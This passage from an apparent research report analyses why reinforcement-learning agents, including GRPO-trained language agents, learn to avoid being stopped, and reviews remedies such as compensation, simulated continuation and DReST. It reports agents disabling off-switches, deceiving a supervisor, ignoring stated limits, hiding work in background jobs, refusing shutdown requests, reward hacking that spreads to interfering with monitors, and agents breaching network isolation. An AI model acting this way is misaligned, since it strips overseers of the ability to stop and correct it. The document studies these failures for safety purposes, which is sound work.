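| Reward maximisation | The rewards the agent actually collects | Evolution strategy | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | The best action in the next state | Q-learning | No | No |
| Policy value, virtual | An action drawn from the agent's own policy | Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa | No | No |
| Policy value, empirical | The action carried out, including any change | Empirical Sarsa, the ordinary version | Yes | No |

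All of these objectives lead to the same best policies unless something changes the agent's actions. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future interventions but ignores any intervention on its current action. Langlois and Everitt also show that its equations sometimes have no solution, in which case their convergence proof doesn't apply.

The off-switch results described earlier match the table, since only Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch. Each algorithm's final policies agreed across all its training runs (15 according to the plots, 10 according to the appendix).

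The evolution strategy was also the only algorithm that deceived the supervisor in the test with simulated oversight. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", where an agent cooperates until it is safe not to.

### Why "off-policy" doesn't settle the matter

Langlois and Everitt show that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy doesn't determine how it behaves, although Leike and colleagues had explained their results by that difference. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but ends with the same policy as Q-learning, which is off-policy. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy, both also on-policy, behave differently from Virtual Sarsa and from each other.

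A small change in settings can also make an off-policy algorithm lose its indifference. Rainbow can add up the rewards from several steps before relying on an estimate of later rewards. Leike and colleagues limited it to one step because, with three, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky that makes an agent's later moves random. The extra steps included the consequences of those random moves. GRPO goes much further, since it uses the result of the entire attempt and no estimate.

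The distinction matters because researchers now describe GRPO as both on-policy and off-policy. Yao and Chen (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, derive a close relative of GRPO without assuming that the current model produced the training data. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, train with attempts from much older versions of the model. Their method divides training into a few large stages, such as four, and matches or exceeds standard GRPO on mathematics in about half the time.

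"Off-policy" in these papers refers to which version of the model produced an attempt. An attempt from an older version that timed out still scores 0, and training still makes its text less likely. The label is therefore no reason to expect GRPO to ignore stops.

### Where GRPO belongs

Langlois and Everitt wrote before GRPO existed, so we have to infer where it fits in their scheme. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which uses GRPO to train agents to call tools safely, defines the goal as maximising the expected reward of whole attempts. This is reward maximisation, and the expected reward includes the scores of stopped attempts. GRPO should therefore give agents an incentive to avoid being stopped, which agrees with the formula v − c.

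The second incentive probably applies only in part. A policy gradient compares texts produced by one model. Suppose a filter blocks any command that contains the word "delete". Attempts that word the command differently get through and score above their group, so GRPO reinforces that wording. Suppose instead that a supervisor examines the model's internal workings and, if something looks dangerous, aborts all its attempts with the same probability. The attempts in a group come from the same model, so the inspection gives none of them an advantage, and the update has no term that favours internal workings that would pass. An evolution strategy does create this incentive, because it compares models with different parameters.

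By the same reasoning, a policy gradient would probably behave like Empirical Sarsa in the test with simulated oversight. An agent that chooses the real task writes nothing in the simulation during that episode, so training gives it no credit for honesty there. It would learn to exploit the simulation, find that the supervisor aborts the real task, and return to the simulation. But if each episode contained both the supervisor's check and the real task, training on the final score would also credit honest behaviour during the check. GRPO could then learn the same deception as the evolution strategy. This argument also leaves out the possibility that a large network might carry habits from one situation to another.

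Langlois and Everitt's one experiment with REINFORCE is a reason to be careful with such predictions. The agent chose between actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and the software tended to carry out whichever actions the policy made unlikely. The evolution strategy learned to give the best action a low probability and averaged a reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa ignored the reversal and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE chose the actions worth 1 and 0 almost equally often and averaged −0.54, so it neither maximised reward nor ignored the reversal.

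They leave an explanation to future work. One likely cause is that the intervention depended directly on the policy's probabilities, and the standard policy-gradient update omits that dependence. This cause wouldn't apply to a timer or a text filter, which depends on what the agent does rather than on its probabilities. It could apply if a supervisor rewrote the agent's text and the trainer treated the new text as the agent's own.

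### What a learned value function could change

PPO and A2C train a second network to estimate state values and use its estimates as the baseline. This makes the updates less noisy but doesn't by itself make the agent indifferent to stops. The A2C agent still learned to disable the off switch.

The estimate is more useful for bootstrapping at a stop. But if the timer always ends an attempt at the same time, the network never learns from attempts that continued past that point, so its estimate there is a guess based on earlier states.

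Learning action values would be a larger change, and researchers have begun to find ways to do it for language models. *Q♯* (2025) keeps the original model's weights fixed and guides its output with a learned value function. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to make value estimates that are consistent over a whole attempt, with one attempt per problem and no second network.

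Neither method was designed to handle interruptions, and learning values doesn't guarantee that an agent will be indifferent to being interrupted. A method that checks its estimates against the rewards of a whole attempt would probably learn from a timeout with a score of 0, just as Rainbow learned about the whisky when it used three steps. To get the same indifference as Q-learning, the training software would have to record the stop as a changed action and continue the calculation from the action the agent would otherwise have chosen.

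Developers could then choose which stops the agent learns about. They could record a person's interruption as a changed action, so that the agent ignores it when learning, and treat the timer as part of the task, so that the agent plans around it. The agent would still have a reason to raise the time limit if it could access the settings file.

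## From a training incentive to a general tendency

Outcome reward can give an agent an incentive to avoid being stopped, and GRPO probably passes that incentive on. It doesn't follow that the agent will resist a person who tells it to stop. That conclusion needs six premises:

1. Stops happen in training and score below what the agent would have earned by continuing.
2. The agent can influence whether or when a stop comes.
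3. It sometimes does so during training, so there is something to reinforce.
4. The credit goes to avoiding stops and not only to working faster.
5. The agent learns something general, such as "keep going until the task is done", and not something specific, such as "finish within this budget".
6. What it learns survives instruction-following and safety training.

If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 26%. Even if one premise were false, an agent could still resist being stopped for other reasons.

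### Stops that score below continuing

Mechanical limits clearly satisfy the first premise in some pipelines. About a tenth of late attempts in Liufu and colleagues' run filled the token budget, and about a fifth of early attempts in Song and colleagues' training ran out of tokens or turns. Liu and colleagues give a score of 0 to attempts that hit a limit.

Other developers pause cut-off attempts, leave them out of the training update or give them partial credit. These choices can shrink or even reverse the incentive to avoid stops. Developers can check whether their own pipeline creates this incentive by reading its scoring code and counting its stops.

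The premise is much weaker for human interruptions, because published training for language agents includes almost none. The argument therefore depends on a tendency learned from timers and counters generalising to interruptions by people.

### Limits outside the agent's reach

An agent can avoid running out of time by working faster, or by changing or ignoring the time limit. Only changing or ignoring the limit resembles resistance to being stopped, and many training pipelines, such as that of Song and colleagues, keep the limit where the agent cannot do either.

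If trying to move a limit doesn't change the chance of a stop, the attempt earns the agent no reward and uses up steps. An agent trained only under such limits should therefore learn not to tamper with them.

The objection fails when the limit is only stated in the instructions. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with GRPO on tasks of this kind. In one task, the agent had to complete computing jobs using local resources and requests to an outside service. The instructions set an allowance for outside requests, but the service kept working after the allowance ran out. The agent could always complete the basic task within the allowance, but it could earn more by exceeding it.

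Shen trained one agent on the task reward alone and another on the same reward with 1 subtracted for any attempt that broke a rule. An overrun counts as profitable in the table if the attempt scored higher than was possible within the allowance.

| Result with the restricted allowance | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a profitable overrun | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
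| Attempts that broke a rule at any point | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Share of the work completed | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

This is good evidence that outcome reward can teach an agent to ignore a limit it has read and understood well enough to obey. But nothing stopped the agent when it reached the limit, so it didn't learn to avoid being stopped. Shen also deliberately left the forbidden actions available.

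An agent may learn to overrun time limits even if only a few are within its reach. When a quarter of the training tasks rewarded overruns, the agent made rewarded overruns in 18.8% of attempts, compared with 81.3% for an agent trained for as long on such tasks alone. With more training, the first agent reached 97.9%. Moving most limits out of reach may therefore slow the habit down without preventing it.

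Developers can also be wrong about what an agent can reach. Shen cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, looking for solutions to their tasks, exploited weaknesses in the infrastructure to get around network isolation and enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The designers had meant the network boundary, like a timer, to hold regardless of what the agents did.

After training, an agent may work on a user's own computer, where it can start background processes and edit settings. If the agent could not change any of the limits in training, training cannot have directly reinforced using those actions to get around a limit. The agent would have to generalise from what it did learn, which under a fixed limit was probably to work faster.

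### Whether training samples the behaviour

Elaborate tampering, such as editing a timer's settings file, may be too rare in training for a policy gradient to reinforce. Ignoring a limit is much easier to discover than disabling one, because the agent only has to continue what it was already doing. Shen's model made profitable overruns in 12.5% of attempts before this training. At that rate, about two in three groups of eight attempts would contain at least one profitable overrun.

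Shen also reports that the trained model committed violations on tasks where the untrained model had committed none. For the outside-service task, this comparison used 36 attempts at nine tasks. But a model that breaks a rule in 5% of attempts has about a 16% chance of showing no violations in 36 attempts, so training may have made a rare behaviour more common there rather than creating a new one.

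### Faster work or avoidance

Working faster often earns the same credit as avoiding the stop, with less risk, as it did for the quick policy in the shop example. If an agent can get the top score honestly within the limit, it eventually has nothing to gain by avoiding the stop.

Shen's tasks rule this out by design, since the best attempt that breaks the rules always scores higher than the best one that follows them. Under the restricted allowance, the agent trained on task reward alone raised the share of work it completed by 0.233, while the agent trained with the penalty raised it by 0.014. The penalized agent was almost as capable, completing 0.965 of the work when the instructions allowed more outside requests, compared with 0.999 for the reward-only agent. So most of the reward-only agent's extra output under the restricted allowance probably came from breaking the rule.

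Whether time limits reward avoiding being stopped depends on how tight they are. A limit that leaves enough time for good work mainly rewards efficiency. If many tasks can't be finished in time, and the agent can extend the limit, even a perfectly efficient agent would score higher by extending it. Developers could estimate how often extra time would help by letting some attempts run past the limit and comparing their success rate with that of attempts stopped at the limit.

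### Two agents with identical records

Suppose developers train two agents to fix bugs under a 30-minute limit that neither can change. Both submit after 18 minutes on average, reach the limit in 5% of attempts and have the same success rate. One has learned to finish within the budget, while the other has learned to keep running until its task is done and works quickly because that was the only way to avoid being cut off. Their attempts are the same, so they earn the same rewards, and training cannot favour one habit over the other.

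A shorter time limit wouldn't distinguish the fast agent from the staying agent, because both would hurry. A timer that the agents can edit is a better test, but its results would be hard to interpret. The fast agent might extend the limit because it wants its repair to pass, and the staying agent might not think of editing the timer.

The test of willingness described earlier, a stop request when the repair is nearly finished, would separate the fast agent from the staying agent more clearly. If the request comes after ten minutes, the staying agent has a reason to carry on. The fast agent's habit of finishing on time doesn't give it one, because the time limit is still far away.

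Another experiment could make the two habits conflict. Suppose the agent can run its tests in the terminal, which takes five minutes and can be interrupted with the stop key, or as a background job, which takes nine minutes and keeps running after the stop key is pressed. It has time for either. An agent that had learned to work fast would choose the terminal, while one that had learned to avoid being stopped would choose the background job if it expected an interruption.

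The experimenter should also run both tests on the model from before this training, since it may already have ignored some stop requests. Another useful control would be to send a stop request after the agent has submitted its work. If the agent resists even then, it has learned something beyond finishing its task.

#### Why the habit might stay specific

A timer usually ends an agent's attempt without a message, so the agent never responds to the stop, and training can only reinforce what it did beforehand. A person's request to stop, by contrast, arrives as text, and what matters is how the agent responds. Becoming very good at avoiding timeouts therefore gives an agent no practice at refusing requests to stop.

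For this reason, a general habit of avoiding being stopped might first appear as behavior that prevents interruptions. For example, the agent could learn to work where people are less likely to interrupt it, yet still obey every stop request it receives.

Varied limits in training could also make a general tendency more likely. If every attempt ends at 30 minutes, an agent can avoid the limit by learning to submit by minute 25. If attempts end at different times, or because the agent runs out of tokens or turns or is refused approval, a general habit of avoiding being stopped may be easier to learn than many specific ones. This is a conjecture, since none of the training runs described earlier tested it.

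### Studies of spread from narrow habits

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 short descriptions of a game in which it could press a button to get more time and then reach a more valuable coin. After training with ordinary rewards, the model pressed the button and took the more valuable coin in all 1,000 test cases.

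The researchers then gave the model 100 new prompts in which it could influence a human overseer to shut it down later. It chose to do so 91% of the time, compared with 47% for a model trained to be neutral about how long it runs.

The new prompts also offered more coins for influencing the overseer, so the result doesn't establish that a habit learned with a button carried over to a person. In the published example, leaving the overseer alone was worth 23.5 coins on average and influencing the overseer was worth 24.5. The prompt included a statement that using influence would give a higher expected value. A model that had only learned to take more coins would make the same choice. There is also no result for an untrained model, and 47% is about what choosing between the two options at random would give.

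#### From cheating on tests to disrupting oversight

More evidence comes from studies of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models that learned to hack the company's own coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with four open models. As a control, they gave models the same training with the flaws removed.

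In one version, the prompt described the possible hacks and included an instruction not to use them. Most of the models learned to hack anyway and then interfered with a monitoring system, or framed a colleague, more often than the control models did. In the runs with the worst overall scores, interference with monitoring ranged from 1% to 18%. The largest model showed little increase. Golechha and colleagues call the spread inconsistent. For most results, they picked a checkpoint by hand, just after hacking had peaked.

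Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it had to cheat to pass. They trained five models per condition and scored each on ten measures of misconduct, including whether it would use blackmail to block the introduction of a system that could detect misaligned behaviour. Misconduct rose as the models began to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), which Jose and Stastny cite, reports misconduct in models trained on demonstrations of reward hacking.

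The prompt's wording on cheating made a large difference. When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still learned to cheat, but its misconduct scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to cheat. According to Jose and Stastny, however, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in their models.

If the first result is right, a habit spreads partly because the model associates it with wrongdoing. Running past a forbidden limit could then spread to other misconduct, but finishing early probably wouldn't, because there is nothing wrong with it. So it matters even more whether agents can reach their limits in training. It also means these studies are only indirect evidence about stops, because the models learned to cheat on tests, not to avoid being stopped, and neither study reports how the models responded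 to a plain request to stop.

In other results, the trained behavior spread less. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking, and it scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, the same as a model trained without hacking. However, an internal feature that they associate with a "toxic persona" became more active, which they suggest could be an early warning of misalignment.

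#### Why the control matters

Almost any fine-tuning may change what a model says about being shut down. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking training data with unexpected effects on a small model. They chose 64 of the datasets for a study with human judges, eight for each of eight behaviours. Only eight were meant to cause resistance to shutdown, but 67% of all 64 did.

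The affected model's training involved no stopped episodes or outcome reward. Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made it more willing to engage with questions about shutdown that it had previously answered with stock disclaimers or refusals. They had selected the datasets for their side effects, so 67% is not an estimate for ordinary training data. They also measured only single replies.

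Still, a study that compares a trained agent only with its untrained version could mistake this effect for a learned habit of avoiding being stopped. Such a study also needs control models with the same amount and kind of training but without the habit, as in Golechha and colleagues' experiment.

### Whether the habit survives other training

A model that follows instructions well has a simple reason to stop when told to. Results with Shen's penalty also suggest that developers can prevent or remove the overrun habit through training without losing much useful work. The effect carried over to 32 new tasks in which the requirements for evidence and approval changed midway. Agents trained with the penalty finished these tasks without breaking a rule in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for agents trained on task reward alone.

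Ending training earlier may also help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that monitoring a model during fine-tuning and stopping early can often prevent narrow bad examples from leading to general misconduct. Bad medical advice was an exception, because the misconduct appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task.

These remedies have limits. The penalty reduced violations but did not eliminate them when Shen introduced it only after an agent had learned to overrun its allowance. The penalty also has to be larger than the reward for breaking the rule. In the shop example, the policy that disables the stop scores 0.19 more than the honest one when stops score 0. If the developers detected only a third of the edits to the settings file, they would need a penalty of more than 0.57 for each one they caught.

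Training that comes before reinforcement learning may not protect the model either. Llama-3.3-70B had already learned to follow instructions when Jose and Stastny began, and 24 updates were enough to teach it to cheat. They also tried to keep cheating from spreading to other misconduct by first training models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The models expressed this view when questioned, even under pressure. But after learning to cheat, they had misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 per run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models trained without the documents. A model's stated attitude towards stopping may be an equally poor guide to what it will learn from later training.

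Training an agent to obey stop requests also covers only the requests it receives. If the agent has moved its work to a background job that the stop key doesn't end, it can obey the request while the job keeps running. Developers would have to test what the agent does before a request as well as how it responds.

### Rival explanations

Cullen and colleagues write in their introduction that frontier models have recently resisted shutdown in various toy settings. That resistance alone doesn't confirm the six premises, because at least two other explanations also predict it.

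| Explanation | Why the agent carries on | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome training | Finishing has earned reward, and being stopped hasn't | Scoring stops differently in training |
| Ambiguous instructions | The agent can't tell whether the request is genuine or takes priority over the task | A clear request from a verified source |
| Imitation of text | The agent has learned from writing in which machines or people value continuing | Different training text |

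Ambiguity accounts for part of the resistance. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that most models complied more often when they could check who had sent a shutdown request. On one benchmark, Qwen 3.8 27B did not comply with 47.5% of requests without the check and 11.7% with it. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 23% and 0%. The version with the check also gave the models explicit instructions on how to stop, so verification may not explain the whole difference.

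*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a sceptical review, makes a similar point about an earlier experiment. Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 67% of the time when the instructions said to allow it even if it interfered with the task. The rate fell to 2% when the instructions said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. The review questions whether such results support predictions of catastrophic resistance.

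Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. Biyani and colleagues found that in recorded sessions with software developers, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said that the task came first or that they were nearly finished. One would expect outcome training to produce these reasons, but a model could also have learned them from human writing, and a stated reason may not be the real cause.

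Compliance also varied with the wording of the request. Without the check, models were least likely to comply when told to stop because they had used 95% of their token budget. They ignored or refused this request 20.6% of the time on one benchmark and 31.1% on another, compared with 0.9% and 3.1% for a request from a human overseer. After a budget message, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly "before running out of budget".

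This pattern fits a specific habit of finishing within a budget better than a general habit of resisting people. The model seems to have treated an order to stop as a deadline, much as Devin's model rushed when it thought its context window was nearly full. But ambiguity would also explain the pattern, because a budget warning is easier to read as advice to hurry than an overseer's order is.

Imitation can teach a model at least the language of resistance to being stopped, without any reward for finishing tasks. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on answers in which it described its continued operation as worth preserving. When the model later played a university help desk during an account migration, it recommended keeping itself available, although the user had repeatedly asked for a short incident note. It did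 not refuse or deceive anyone. The control model was also trained on answers that recommended continuation, but without a personal stake in it, so comparing the two models may understate the effect of the training text.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to vary only how stopped episodes are scored in training and then test how the agents respond when a person asks them to stop. Such an experiment could separate the effect of outcome training from the effects of ambiguous requests and imitated text, which would be the same for every agent.

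Researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks with the same limits. Some copies would score 0 when stopped, and others would score an estimate of the reward they could have expected from continuing. Half of each group would have a timer they could edit, and the other half would have a timer on a separate machine. After training, every copy would receive the same clear, verified stop request while its work was unfinished and still worth a reward.

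If the copies that lost reward when stopped obeyed less often, even if they could never change the timer, the likely cause would be a general habit. If only the copies with an editable timer disobeyed more, resistance would seem to depend on practice in removing limits. If all the copies behaved alike, how stops were scored would probably matter less than the wording of the request or the text the model had learned from.

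Each condition would need several training runs. Golechha et al. trained the same small model twice with different random seeds, and it framed its colleague in 65% of tests after one run and 39% after the other. With only one run per condition, a difference that large could easily arise by chance.

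## Rewards that make being stopped neutral

Training gives an agent no reason to avoid or seek stops if a stopped episode is scored at its continuation value, v. Stuart Armstrong proposed a more general version, utility indifference, before his work with Orseau on safe interruptibility. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a correcting term in the agent's utility function, which measures how much the agent values each outcome. The term varies so that shutting down always has the same expected utility as continuing.

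### Paying for the lost reward

Bootstrapping, as in Pardo and colleagues' experiments, applies the same idea to time limits by using an estimate of v. Any error in the estimate gives the agent an incentive to avoid or cause stops. If the estimate is 0.1 too low, the agent gains 0.1 for each stop it avoids, and if it is 0.1 too high, it gains the same amount for each stop it causes.

It isn't enough for the estimate to be right on average. Suppose the shop agent is on track in 60% of attempts, where v is 0.9, and stuck in the other 40%, where v is 0.2. An estimator that can't tell the two cases apart pays 0.62 for every stop, which is the correct average. If stops come equally often in both cases, an agent that leaves the timer alone scores 0.62 on average. An agent that raises the time limit when it is on track and stalls until the timer runs out when it is stuck scores

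0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.62 = 0.788

The second agent scores more although it never repairs anything after getting stuck. If the estimator is a neural network that reads the agent's text, the agent could also raise its compensation by writing confidently about its progress.

One drawback of even perfect compensation is that the agent still receives it in full when a person stopped the agent to prevent harm that the tests don't cover.

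Indifference also gives the agent no reason to keep the stop key working. Suppose the shop agent's clean-up script accidentally kills the program that listens for the key. Restarting that program takes a step and earns nothing, so an indifferent agent leaves it off. Thornley and colleagues attribute this objection to *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Soares and colleagues wanted agents that tend to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break.

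### Rewarding the agent for stopping

A more obvious approach, rewarding the agent for stopping when asked, can teach it to provoke such requests. Suppose the shop agent has an 80% chance of success if nobody stops it, and stopping on request scores 1, the same as success. A person asks it to stop in 2% of ordinary attempts, but in 60% of attempts where it opens the customer records for no clear reason. Ordinary attempts average 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.804. Attempts where it opens the records average 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.92, so training reinforces opening them.

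Martin and colleagues' agent with only negative rewards is an extreme case, since it shuts down as soon as it can. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that its definition counts such an agent as not resisting shutdown. A test that measures only resistance would therefore pass a useless agent, or one that misbehaves to get itself stopped.

Some researchers have proposed giving an agent the goal of being shut down and having it do useful work to reach that goal. Thornley and colleagues object that the agent might behave badly on purpose, or do serious harm to ensure that nobody could turn it back on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, however, does not assume that encouraging a shutdown request is undesirable when the agent's own actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

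Developers can reward compliance without giving an agent a reason to seek stop requests if they penalise disobedience and pay no bonus for obedience. Suppose an agent expects to score 0.8 if it continues its task. If it stops on request, it receives that 0.8, but if it ignores the request, it loses 0.5 from its final score, leaving 0.3 on average. An agent that always complies therefore expects 0.8 whether or not it is asked to stop. However, an agent that hasn't yet learned to comply scores higher when nobody asks, so early in training the penalty also rewards preventing requests. The penalty also requires developers to detect disobedience, including work that continues in the background.

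#### Grading the handover

An agent that stops well saves its files, ends its background jobs and leaves a note on what remains. Developers could grade this, but doing so can create the same problem as a bonus for stopping. If a stopped attempt scores only its handover grade, a stuck agent with a 20% chance of success can score 0.95 by being stopped and writing an excellent note.

Multiplying the continuation value v by the grade prevents this, because the result can never exceed v. But it leaves a small incentive to avoid stops. With a v of 0.8 and a typical grade of 0.9, a stopped attempt scores 0.72, so each stop lowers the agent's score by 0.08.

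A better rule would grade a handover in every attempt, whether or not anyone stops the agent. For example, the training software could save the agent's files at a random moment and test whether another copy of the model can continue from them. The agent would earn this part of its score either way, so being stopped would bring no extra reward. None of the experiments described in this report tests this suggestion.

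### Letting the interrupted agent carry on in a simulation

In *Enter the Matrix*, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison propose letting an interrupted agent continue in a simulation, where it goes on earning reward as though it had not been interrupted. This avoids having to calculate compensation. They argue that the right amount is hard to compute and that the agent must also receive it in the right states.

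When a person presses the button, the software replaces the input from the robot's sensors with input from a virtual copy of the world, sends the agent's commands to a virtual robot, and halts the real robot so that the person can move it by remote control.

Returning the agent to the real robot is harder, because the person may have moved the robot far from its work. If the agent lost reward on the way back, it could still learn to avoid the button. Riedl and Harrison therefore use a temporary, non-learning copy of the agent to steer the real robot back while the original keeps learning in the simulation. When the robot reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever received, the software deletes the copy and the original takes over.

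They tested this with a Q-learning agent in a small gridworld. The agent earned 10 points for each step in a goal cell and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around and pressed the button whenever they passed it. Each press moved the agent away from the goal. The agent could disable the button by going to its cell. Each agent trained for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps.

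| Training condition | Total reward per trial | Does the agent disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button | 9,967 | No |
| Ordinary button | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation, with the gradual return | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation, with an immediate return | 9,758 | No |

Each step away from the goal leaves the agent 11 points worse off, because it loses 1 point and misses out on 10. Disabling the ordinary button therefore reduced its reward by the equivalent of two such steps. With the gradual return, the real robot spent 263 steps away from its work, but the agent's reward did not fall.

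With the immediate return, the agent lost 209 points, or 19 steps, so it would have gained by disabling the button, but it didn't discover this. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button and removed the 1-point penalty, the agent with the immediate return disabled it every time, while the agent with the gradual return still didn't disable it.

The method needs a convincing simulation, which is trivial to build for a gridworld but not for a street full of people. If the task is harder in the simulation, the agent may learn to avoid the button, as it may when compensation is too low. If the task is easier, the agent may learn to get itself interrupted, as it may when compensation is too high. Riedl and Harrison also assume that the agent can't inspect or change the software that redirects its input, and they offer no formal proof that the method always works.

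#### A version for coding agents

A coding agent's environment is often a container, which the training software can copy exactly. When an attempt is stopped, the software could copy the files and the text so far, let the copy finish without the stop, and give the stopped attempt the copy's final score. The average of these scores is v, so nobody has to estimate v. The agent also doesn't need to believe anything false, because the copy only supplies a score.

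Continuing stopped attempts uses up the computing time that a limit is meant to save. To use less, the software could continue a random tenth of them, count each of those ten times and discard the rest, although this would make the updates noisier. It would also be difficult to copy a live website or a person whose answers the agent needs.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

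Compensation and simulation both try to make a stop as good as continuing. Elliott Thornley's proposal is to train agents that don't compare the two at all. In this work, a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent's shutdown, and its length is the time that this takes. Thornley wants agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
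- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley and colleagues define preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

A POST agent can lack a preference between two trajectories without valuing them equally. Suppose a short trajectory earns one coin, one long trajectory earns one coin and another earns two. The agent always chooses the two-coin long trajectory over the one-coin long trajectory, but it chooses at random between the short trajectory and either long one. If it valued the short trajectory exactly as much as each long one, it would have to value the two long ones equally too.

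Such preferences are incomplete because the agent can't rank every pair of outcomes. Theorems by Soares and colleagues and by Thornley predict that agents will often try to cause or prevent their own shutdown, but these theorems assume complete preferences, so they don't apply to this agent.

#### From POST to neutrality

An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley and colleagues argue that a competent POST agent wouldn't do this outside training:

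1. In the real world, an agent can never be certain when its shutdown will come. Whatever it does, an early shutdown and a late one both remain possible. It therefore chooses between lotteries, meaning sets of possible trajectories with a probability for each.
2. If the agent satisfies POST and meets three conditions of consistency, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, it also has no preference between lotteries that differ in which lengths are possible.
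3. A competent agent doesn't pay to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them. For example, suppose an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours. You wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the wheel.
4. The agent therefore won't pay to make an early or a late shutdown more likely. Thornley and colleagues call this property neutrality.
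5. Resisting shutdown nearly always takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could spend on its goals. A neutral agent therefore doesn't resist.

The overseer test that Cullen and colleagues gave their language models illustrates neutrality. In their published example, the agent has two options:

| Option | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
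| Leave the overseer alone | 21 coins (90% chance) | 46 coins (10% chance) | 23.5 |
| Influence the overseer | 8 coins (25% chance) | 30 coins (75% chance) | 24.5 |

An agent that maximises its average reward influences the overseer. A neutral agent instead compares the options separately for each possible shutdown time. Leaving the overseer alone earns more reward for both times, so the neutral agent always does that.

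### The DReST reward

Thornley and colleagues designed a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) to train agents to satisfy POST. The agent attempts the same task in a series of mini-episodes, which together make up a meta-episode. The more often the agent has already chosen a trajectory length in the series, the less reward it gets for choosing that length again.

In their experiments, the agent collects coins, and the reward for a coin in mini-episode i is

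reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (value of the coin / m)

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length in the series, and k is the number of lengths available. The divisor m is the greatest total coin value the agent could collect in a trajectory of this length. Dividing by m keeps a longer trajectory from earning more just because it gives access to more valuable coins.

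Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, short and long. The agent collects the best available coin each time, so the last factor is 1. In three mini-episodes, it chooses short, short and long:

| Mini-episode (i) | Length | Earlier choices of that length (a) | Exponent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Short | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Long | 0 | −1 | 1.11 |

The agent earns 3.06 in total. If it had chosen the short length a third time, it would have earned 0.90 in the last mini-episode and 2.85 in total. An agent that chooses each length with equal probability averages 3.00.

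An agent that remembered its earlier choices could plan a series like the one in the table and earn more than 3.00. Training therefore prevents the agent from remembering those choices or observing which mini-episode it is in. It has to use the same probabilities in every mini-episode, and its best policy is to choose lengths at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of more than one mini-episode, every policy that maximises the DReST reward chooses all lengths equally often and collects the most valuable coins possible for each length.

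DReST suits the algorithms that developers use for language models. Policy-gradient methods can learn to choose at random, unlike standard versions of methods such as Q-learning. GRPO already makes several attempts at the same task, although the software would have to order those attempts so that it could count earlier choices. Real tasks can end at thousands of different moments, so developers would probably have to group task lengths into a few ranges.

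### Experiments in gridworlds and with a language model

Thornley and colleagues measured the agent's usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Neutrality here means how evenly the agent chooses between lengths. With two lengths, it ranges from 0, if the agent always chooses the same one, to 1, if it chooses each half the time.

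In the main gridworld, an episode lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The most valuable coin within reach was worth 2 in a four-step episode and 3 in an eight-step one. Ten agents trained with DReST, and ten default agents trained with the value of the coins as their only reward. Training used a simple policy-gradient algorithm with a table instead of a neural network, and each agent played 131,072 mini-episodes.

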